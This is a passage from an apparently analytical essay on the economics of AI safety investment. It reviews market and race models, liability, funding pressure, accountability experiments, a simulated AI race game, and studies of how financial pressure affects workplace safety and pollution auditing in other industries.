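*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, rather than a race between labs for a single prize. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents like this cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by collecting more data and training the model further.

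If the provider invests little in safety itself, each firm invests about

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k is the amount of safety data the firm collects and trains on.
- b is the accident penalty, which is how much accidents add to the cost of each unit sold when the model has had only basic safety training.
- β is how quickly accidents fall as data increases. When β is 1, doubling the data halves them.
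- A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its cost per unit.
- λ is the cost of collecting and using one more piece of data.

The formula comes from balancing the firm's accident costs, Abk^(−β), against its data costs, λk. At the best level of investment, one more piece of data saves as much as it costs, so βAb/k^(β+1) = λ. Solving for k gives the formula.

When β is 1, quadrupling the accident penalty doubles the firm's investment. If A and λ are also 1, raising the penalty b from 100 to 400 raises investment k from 10 to 20. The number of accidents halves, but their total cost to the firm doubles from 10 to 20, because each one costs four times as much. Higher fines improve safety, but with diminishing returns. If the provider does more safety training, each firm does correspondingly less, because both contributions count towards the same total.

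Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets the firm sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. The firm gains from these customers, but they are not new sales for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that when β is 1 and five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each invests about 53% more than would maximise industry profit.

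More competitors don't always bring more safety, because each firm sells less in a crowded market and so has less to gain from lowering its costs. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five reduces each firm's investment by about 17%.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it pays the full cost of making its model safer but recovers only part of the benefit through negotiated access fees. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider with half the bargaining power can end up collecting only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models.

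An industry that maximises its profit can still cause too much harm. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents, and the model excludes catastrophic risks altogether.

### Why the models disagree

In the race models, a firm gains most by being first, and safety takes time or resources that it could have used to get ahead. If a firm causes a disaster, its rivals suffer as much as it does. Competition therefore penalises careful firms. In Tsoy's model there is no final prize, and safety costs money but doesn't make a firm fall behind in a race. An accident hurts the firm that sold the product, so competition penalises careless firms instead.

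The models describe different dangers, and an AI company may face both. Tsoy's model fits a chatbot that insults customers, because customers can complain or leave. The race models fit better when an AI system might help someone build a weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers and the harm could be greater than the company could pay for. A company facing both dangers might test thoroughly for failures that customers notice but too little for other failures. The multitask model predicts a similar pattern inside a company, but this pattern would arise even if nobody received a bonus.

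Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, combine parts of both approaches. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If the system is unsafe, it may cause great harm, and the firm pays for only part of it. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and each wants to have entered first. But competition can also lead each firm to hold back and wait for the other to try its system on the public, even when the two would earn more in total if both released immediately.

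### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how requiring the firms that sell AI products to meet a minimum safety standard can make the products less safe. In the simplest version of the model, a developer raises an AI system's safety from zero, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use can then raise it further. In the paper's example, the revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

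If the two companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

If a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching 0.49, the developer can choose to contribute nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit (0.0049) by doing all the work itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer couldn't have done this before the rule, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

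The loss of safety is small in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, there is some weak standard that backfires, though never one at or above the unregulated safety level. Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't have achieved this with a simple promise, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by stopping early.

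Regulation can thus provide the commitment that companies cannot make alone. Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes from the race model that companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Weak rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model, unlike in Laufer and colleagues'. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that accidents cost Tsoy's firms money, so they make up for any safety work the provider leaves out, even when no rule requires them to. A weak rule therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. A stricter rule increases safety investment, though a very strict one might lead firms to give up the AI model or drive the provider out of the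 market. Which economic model fits better depends on whether the firms that adapt AI models can make up for a provider's poor safety work, which a small firm probably can't do if it cannot retrain or inspect a frontier model.

### Markets, courts and regulators

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes three pressures on companies to make safe products. Customers may pay more for a safer product and avoid companies with a bad reputation. Courts can make companies compensate people they harm. Regulators can set standards and punish companies that break them. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect from each product, companies would invest as much in safety as is best for society.

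Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker for AI than in most other industries. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't adjust what they are willing to pay. The company may also misjudge the risk. People who never bought the product can't respond to harm by no longer buying it. When Askell and colleagues wrote, it was also unclear who would be liable for harm caused by autonomous systems.

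Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always an advantage. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and without a first-mover advantage there is less reason to race. Companies also employ people who care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues analyse a kind of worst case by assuming that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make the assumption true.

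Full liability could make a company too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm its product causes but receive only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues find that a company without competitors chooses the socially best time to release if its share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' gains. If customers gain $2 for each $1 of profit, the company should pay for one third of the harm. With competitors, such a rule corrects only the companies' joint incentives, and each may still want to release first.

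### Limited liability and the appetite for large gains

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but generally don't have to cover debts the company can't pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages a court might order.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. A $300 million safety measure would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm, so society would benefit. But shareholders can lose at most $10 billion, so the measure would save them only an expected $50 million. They would do better without it, even if courts always held the company fully responsible.

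In this example, the measure becomes worthwhile for shareholders once the company is worth more than $60 billion. OpenAI's valuation is many times that, so limited liability does not explain well why it would neglect ordinary harms. It better explains neglect at small start-ups, and neglect of catastrophes whose damage would exceed the value of any company. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive by making companies pay for the risk in advance.

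Investors can make the problem worse, because those who fund start-ups often expect most of them to fail and hope for very large gains from a few. Suppose a careful strategy would make a company worth $2 billion for certain. A fast strategy has a 10% chance of making it worth $30 billion, an 85% chance of making it worthless, and a 5% chance of making it worthless and also causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders. The fast strategy is worth $3 billion on average to investors, so they would choose it. If the harm to outsiders is counted, its average value falls to $0.5 billion, less than that of the careful strategy.

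A founder whose wealth is all in this company might still prefer the certain $2 billion, while a fund with shares in 20 such companies can accept a 90% chance of failure at each. But holding many companies can also encourage caution. An investor with equal stakes in two rival labs gains nothing when one takes the other's customers, and a pension fund with shares across the economy would lose money in a catastrophe that damaged other businesses.

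### The theory of funding pressure

A shortage of money can reduce safety spending even when nobody wants to take extra risks. If a test costs $100 million now and would save the company $150 million in two years, a financially secure company would run it. A company with a 50% chance of surviving that long can expect to save only $75 million, so its owners gain by skipping the test.

The same reasoning applies to racing, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing are more likely to race when they value future profits less. A company that may not survive has a similar reason to value future profits less, because it may not be there to benefit from restraint.

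Large contracts for computing power create pressure to launch a model early when a delay might leave the company unable to pay, or force it to raise money on bad terms. A payment that the company owes whether or not it launches does not by itself make an early launch more attractive.

Raising money can also distort spending before there is any danger of failure. This is the multitask problem again, with investors as the employer and the company as the worker. A company about to raise money has a reason to move staff and computing power to work that improves its revenue and benchmark scores, even if its executives care about safety.

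In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more funding reduces the danger only below the critical market size. The kind of funding also matters, because lenders share in a company's losses but not in its largest gains, and so have more reason than shareholders to insist on caution. When a company is heavily indebted, its shareholders have reason to favour a risky launch, since it might save their investment and the lenders would bear much of any further loss.

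The effect of financial pressure on safety depends partly on how much a company has to lose. A company that is short of cash but expects a profitable future has a strong reason to avoid a scandal before its next funding round, while one that will probably fail anyway has little to lose by releasing a model early.

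## Experiments on accountability, racing and programmers' incentives

Experiments can test the multitask and race models' assumptions about how people respond to rewards and rivals. Most of the relevant experiments were run by psychologists to test whether people judge better when they must defend their methods or when they must answer for their results. Two others are closer to AI development. In one, pairs of strangers competed in a simulated technology race. In the other, engineers who were given different data, instructions and rewards built an algorithm.

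### Defending a method or answering for a result

Experimenters typically tell participants in advance whether they will have to explain how they reached their judgements or whether only their answers will count. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on these experiments, concludes that direct comparisons have mostly favoured the first condition, known as process accountability.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published one of the first comparisons of process and outcome accountability in 1996. Participants judged other people's attitudes and said how likely they were to be right. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. Having to justify how they made their judgments improved participants' calibration in the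 first experiment and their discrimination in the second, but didn't improve overall accuracy in either. It also led them to use irrelevant information more often.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results they can't fully control causes people stress, which worsens their judgement. Sluga found only one experiment that had measured stress, and stress levels were about equal under both kinds of accountability. A better-supported explanation is that people who expect to explain themselves consider the evidence more systematically.

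De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that holding people accountable for how they make a judgement, rather than for how accurate it is, helps with some tasks and not others. In three experiments, participants predicted a number from several clues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each clue had the same effect regardless of the others, but this advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depended on the others.

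Suppose a reviewer estimates how dangerous a model is from two scores, one for how much it knows about making a weapon and one for how often it answers dangerous requests. A model that knows a lot but always refuses adds little danger, as does one that answers everything but knows nothing, so the danger is closer to the product of the scores than to their sum. The reviewer therefore can't weigh each score separately, which makes the task complex even though it involves only two scores.

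De Langhe and colleagues explain the difference by how people solve each kind of task. In a simple task, people can give each clue a weight and add up the results, and they do this better when they expect to explain themselves. In a complex task, they rely more on comparing the new case with similar ones they remember, and process accountability doesn't change how they do that. Patil and colleagues' 2014 review stated that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues reported only that process accountability lost its advantage.

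Comparing process accountability with outcome accountability can't show whether the first helps or the second hurts. In later experiments in Berlin and Basel, 254 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as leg length. Everyone earned money for accurate estimates. Some participants also had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Giving these explanations didn't make people more or less accurate, whether the features added up or multiplied together. Perhaps process accountability does little by itself, and the outcome-accountable groups in earlier experiments did worse because of the pressure. Or perhaps 20 explanations were too few to change how people thought.

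The two groups in these experiments often differed in more than the type of accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the experimenter valued their views. Outcome-accountable participants sometimes met no one and received a bonus for good answers, as in de Langhe and colleagues' experiments. A company that demands written justifications because it doesn't trust its engineers might therefore see less benefit than these experiments suggest.

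Few independent teams have repeated the experiments. In 1992, Simonson and Staw reported that people who had to justify their process put fewer additional resources into a failing course of action than people who had to answer for the outcome. This would be useful to an AI company deciding whether to abandon an expensive model with safety problems. But Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues tried to replicate the effect in two studies (*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, 2021) and, according to Sluga, failed.

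### Following a rule too closely or not closely enough

Companies usually tell their staff which methods they expect, so the quality of those methods matters. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017), participants learned to predict uncertain events from several clues. Process accountability led to more mistakes of conformity (sticking too closely to a rule), and outcome accountability led to more mistakes of deviation (straying too far from one).

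Suppose a rule for predicting which of two events will happen is right 80% of the time, and the exceptions are random. Someone who departs from the rule a fifth of the time, trying to guess the exceptions, is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Process accountability helps because it discourages pointless deviation. But if the rule has gone out of date and is right only 40% of the time, following it is worse than flipping a coin. Outcome accountability then gives people a reason to look for something better.

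Both mistakes are possible in AI testing. A tester might keep running a required test that newer models can easily pass without being safe. Another might skip a test because it has found no failures in 20 launches, although a test for a rare failure should usually find none.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers also ran two studies on group norms. Norms that focused people on themselves reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, while norms that focused them on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. The same formal accountability system could therefore work differently in two teams at the same company if their norms differ.

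Sluga suggests that judging people by their methods (process accountability) may also push them towards elaborate methods that are easy to justify, even when a simpler one would work. Simple rules that ignore most of the information sometimes predict new cases as well as methods that weigh everything, or better, but they can be hard to defend to a supervisor because ignoring information looks careless.

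### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Forecasters could revise their answers to each of the 137 questions until it closed. The organisers gave participants in the main experiment 90 minutes of training in forecasting methods that had improved accuracy in earlier years, then randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability.

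The organisers judged the outcome group only on accuracy. They gave the process group a monthly score out of 100. Half of this score depended on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half depended on how useful other trained forecasters rated each written explanation. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

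The main measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

When the organisers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get those scores by giving the correct answer a probability of about 63%, 61% and 59%, respectively. The outcome and process groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. Among individual forecasters, the difference was only 0.018 points and wasn't statistically significant when the organisers measured errors without squaring them.

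Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Most accountability experiments last a single session, so they would miss an effect like this.

A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but it received no training, and the organisers hadn't randomly assigned people between it and the main experiment. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the poor result, because in a side comparison training made no significant difference to outcome-accountable forecasters (0.28 with it and 0.27 without). Differences between the people in the groups might explain it.

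The process group's weaker performance is surprising, because forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in all three groups. The causal form of Goodhart's law could explain this. People who follow the news closely may revise their forecasts more often, but rewarding frequent revisions doesn't necessarily make anyone follow the news. Deliberate gaming is less likely, because the organisers didn't tell forecasters exactly which behaviours counted.

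Members of the outcome group also received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but received detailed accuracy scores only after the tournament. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback rather than from how the organisers judged them.

Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. People who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Persuasiveness matters in an AI company because the people who test a model often have to convince executives who haven't tested it.

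### Which form suits safety work

The best form of accountability therefore depends on the task. Process accountability is most useful when a good method already exists and results arrive too rarely to judge people by, and outcome accountability is most useful when the best method is uncertain but people can learn what works from frequent, clear results.

Nobody has a method that reliably finds every dangerous ability in a new AI model, which is an argument for outcome accountability. But serious incidents are too rare for a safety team to learn from them the way a forecaster learns from more than a hundred resolved questions. A company could create more frequent results by planting known faults in test models and recording how many its testers find. Testers would then have some freedom to choose their methods, and managers could see whether those methods worked without waiting for an accident.

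Hybrid accountability, which judges people on both process and outcomes, also looks promising. In the tournament, individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as those from the process group. The organisers tested only an equal weighting of the two, though, and a company might need a different one.

### A simulated AI race

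Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people respond to a rival. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

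Players also earned a little in each round. They got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, players could see both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race faced none. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, including their winnings from a separate gambling task.

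Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected choices in the race to depend on a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured by asking each player to pick one of six gambles. The results supported neither hypothesis.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Points for one Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Points each if both always choose Unsafe |
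|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 99 | 7 |

The table covers the 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round on that are in the main regressions. The points are original calculations of average earnings in a nine-round race. For comparison, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each.

The calculations suggest why the level of risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, which creates at most a 10% chance of a setback in a nine-round race. The incentive to do this is almost as strong when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 10%. The level of risk matters much more when both players choose Unsafe. If the maximum is 10%, they earn slightly more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe.

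Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% condition, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition after seeing the first results, with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of them, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

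The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the registered hypotheses had failed. The most consistent finding is that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the regression included. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high. That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

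The evidence that players copied each other is stronger than the evidence for how much they did. The players were randomly matched strangers, so their habits should have been unrelated at the start. If their choices then became correlated, they were probably responding to each other, although they might also have changed in the same way as the race went on. The lower estimate may miss some copying, because two players who led each other to always play Unsafe look much like two who were reckless from the start.

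Copying can also spread restraint, since players were more likely to switch to Safe when their rivals had chosen it. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which firms that can observe and respond to each other sometimes slow down together.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, were slightly more likely to repeat it if they were ahead. In simpler regressions that didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant.

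Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more points. Some players always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, while others start with one of the two and then copy their rival's last move. When players strongly favour higher-scoring strategies, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start does best at 60%, and copying after a Safe start does best at 90%. But in the version that best matches the experiment, players choose much more randomly. A player considering a strategy that earns 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time, so the match only weakly supports the model's explanation of why people choose Unsafe.

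The experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks, because everyone competed for the same prize under the same rules. Testing that would require a comparison group with no rival or with a smaller prize. The danger also differs from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a disaster hurts every team. Here a player could avoid all risk by coming second, but real companies couldn't escape a catastrophe so easily. With a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could earn about 17 points on average by choosing Safe once and narrowly losing, compared with 7 for matching the rival throughout.

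### Data, reminders and rewards for engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) report a 2019 experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly four-fifths were students at a university bootcamp, with 1.2 years of work experience on average, and the rest were freelancers, with 3.9 years. The engineers built small predictive models that have little in common with today's chatbots, but the experiment is a rare case in which researchers randomly varied the conditions under which people built AI.

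Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who weren't in the training data. The researchers knew the real scores, so they could measure systematic errors. They also changed only a person's recorded gender to see whether the prediction changed.

One group of engineers received training data that represented the population well. The other three groups received data that left out some kinds of people, which biased it against women. Of these three, one group received no further help, one received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative data.

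Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when they had better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random scatter rather than bias. The guide helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and they produced worse algorithms than those who had received only the reminder.

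The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Some students needed higher accuracy to pass the assignment, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement, according to the trial's registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019). These differences had the greatest effect on students with representative data, because an hour of work achieved more when the data were good. An AI company might similarly gain little by offering bonuses for safer models to a team that lacks the data or computing power to make them safer.

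The experiment tested rewards under favourable conditions. The researchers graded every algorithm on a representative sample, so reducing bias improved the score that determined the reward. If a company judged its engineers on data with the same gaps as the training data, a stronger reward could encourage them to reproduce the bias more precisely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the multitask problem.

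The engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias didn't write less biased algorithms. But two men's prediction errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy.

Prompts had a clearer effect in experiments on computer security. In 2017 and 2018, Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write code for storing users' passwords. None of the students stored them securely unless the instructions asked for it. A common explanation was that they would have done so for a company. The researchers then gave a similar task to hired freelancers, who also generally failed to store passwords securely without a prompt. The instruction may have worked better than the reminder did in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment because secure password storage has well-known standard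 methods, whereas correcting a biased sample takes more judgement.

### From short tasks to companies

A setback in the race game cost a player a few pounds. That may have made people more reckless than they would be with a company to lose, but the reward for winning was small too. The proportion of Unsafe choices therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI companies cut corners. The tendency to copy rivals is more likely to carry over to companies, because it doesn't depend on a particular amount of money. But players saw every choice their rival made, while companies see each other's releases and benchmark scores but much less of each other's testing. Companies may therefore copy their rivals' release dates more than their safety practices.

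The participants also made their decisions alone. In a company, several people may have to agree to a release, and some of them may have the job of raising objections. That could prevent a reckless choice, or each person could assume that someone else has checked. Pressure to conform is probably also stronger in a company, because a manager can affect someone's career and an experimenter usually can't. Most accountability experiments used students, who had no such career at stake.

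None of these experiments measured real harm to outsiders, and none rewarded people for speed while measuring the care they took. Researchers could adapt Cowgill and colleagues' design by paying some engineers a bonus for finishing early and others a fixed fee, then checking every algorithm for failures that the bonus didn't cover.

A frontier developer could run a more realistic version by changing how it rewards a randomly chosen group of its teams for a year. It would need enough teams for a fair comparison, and because teams often share code and staff, a change in one could affect the others. The developer would also have to measure how careful each team was using something that happens more often than serious incidents, such as the number of planted faults the team missed.

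## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, and none has a long record of comparable figures for the harm it causes. Other industries have better data. Many American employers must log work injuries, and listed companies publish audited accounts. Sometimes a tax change or a credit crisis alters the finances of some companies but not others, so researchers can compare what happens to safety in each group. In India, researchers worked with a regulator to change who chose and paid the pollution auditors at randomly selected factories. These studies can test cause and effect in ways that AI data don't yet allow.

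### Cash shortages and workplace injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from a US government survey to the accounts of 2,251 companies for 2002 to 2009. The records covered 25,380 workplaces, which averaged 353 employees and about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself in different years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the following year. At an average workplace, that is slightly less than one extra injury a year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries didn't predict later debt, so they probably weren't causing it, but poor management could have caused both. A company's cash flow also didn't predict injuries in this comparison. They don't treat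 these results as strong evidence of cause and effect.

They therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | Not statistically significant in one check that matched workplaces by industry |
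| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt about to fall due lost | 11.9% more | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses gained when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil companies |

These percentages are for a change in yearly cash flow of one standard deviation, or 14.6% of a company's assets. The events themselves changed cash flow by less. The tax cut, for example, freed cash worth about 4% of assets at the affected companies and reduced injuries by about 2.4%. The figure for the credit crisis looks too high, since the paper's coefficient implies about 9%.

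The three results are more convincing together than separately. The events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern three times. The tax cut and the oil price also had stronger effects at companies with more debt, as one would expect if a lack of money was holding back safety.

Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of cash cut safety spending because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate to investors. This matches the theory that a company may skip a worthwhile test if it might not survive long enough to benefit. Safety staff at several companies told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets were an important obstacle. But companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so the researchers measured injuries and inferred the cuts.

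Lenders don't necessarily prevent such cuts, although in theory they have more reason than shareholders to insist on caution. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose when companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control, and attributed the increase to pressure to cut costs. Lenders might still oppose a risk that could bankrupt the company, while accepting a rise in ordinary injuries.

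### When higher income makes work more dangerous

More income doesn't always improve safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices. When metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. When only a mine's cash flow rose, injuries fell, as in Cohn and Wardlaw's study.

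The difference makes sense because time spent on safety could be spent producing metal. Suppose an hour's inspection costs a mine $10,000 in lost profit and prevents accidents that would cost it $15,000 on average, so the mine gains by inspecting. If the metal price rises until the lost hour costs $20,000, the mine gains by skipping the inspection, even though it can more easily afford one. Extra cash from elsewhere helps pay for inspections without increasing the profit lost to them.

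An AI company can experience both effects. A funding round is like the extra cash. A surge in customers is more like a high metal price, because the computing power needed for a safety test could earn more by serving those customers. Higher revenue therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing.

Contrary to other research on debt, Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt broke fewer US workplace safety rules. Debt may force managers to run a company more carefully. But Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small and that the study didn't compare each company or workplace with itself over time. It also counted violations rather than injuries, and a company could cut safety spending in ways that hurt more people without breaking any rule.

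### Companies that just meet their earnings forecasts

Listed companies also face pressure from analysts' earnings forecasts. When eBay missed a forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether this pressure affects injuries, using more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met their earnings forecasts or beat them by up to two cents, and 3.69 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher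 at the companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts. In their summary, they put the difference at roughly 12%.

The comparison group included both companies that missed their forecasts and companies that beat them comfortably, which helps rule out some other explanations. The companies that missed should have had the most injuries if injuries simply rose when business was bad, and those that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most if injuries rose when business was good.

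But companies had some control over whether they met the forecast. A company that felt the same pressure and refused to cut corners might have missed by a cent and ended up in the comparison group. The study may therefore overstate how much pressure affects a typical company.

Caskey and Ozel found two likely causes. At companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher when employees produced more and when the company cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes safety training and supervision. They think an approaching target can distract managers and workers from the less obvious risk of injury. This resembles the multitask problem, although the study didn't measure bonuses.

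The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised companies' insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. All three conditions make injuries more expensive or harder to ignore, which suggests that companies respond when they face consequences for harm.

Later studies found similar effects on people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15% more toxic pollution when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. It also describes a 2020 study in which workplace safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The end of quarterly forecasts may have helped, but the new owners also had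 reason to want a clean safety record before selling. An AI company that lists its shares, as Anthropic has filed to do, would face earnings forecasts too, though investors who mainly want growth may care less about a one-cent miss.

### When factories choose their own auditors

Pressure on a company can also affect the people who check its work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. A factory can choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

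Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly chose an auditor for each factory.
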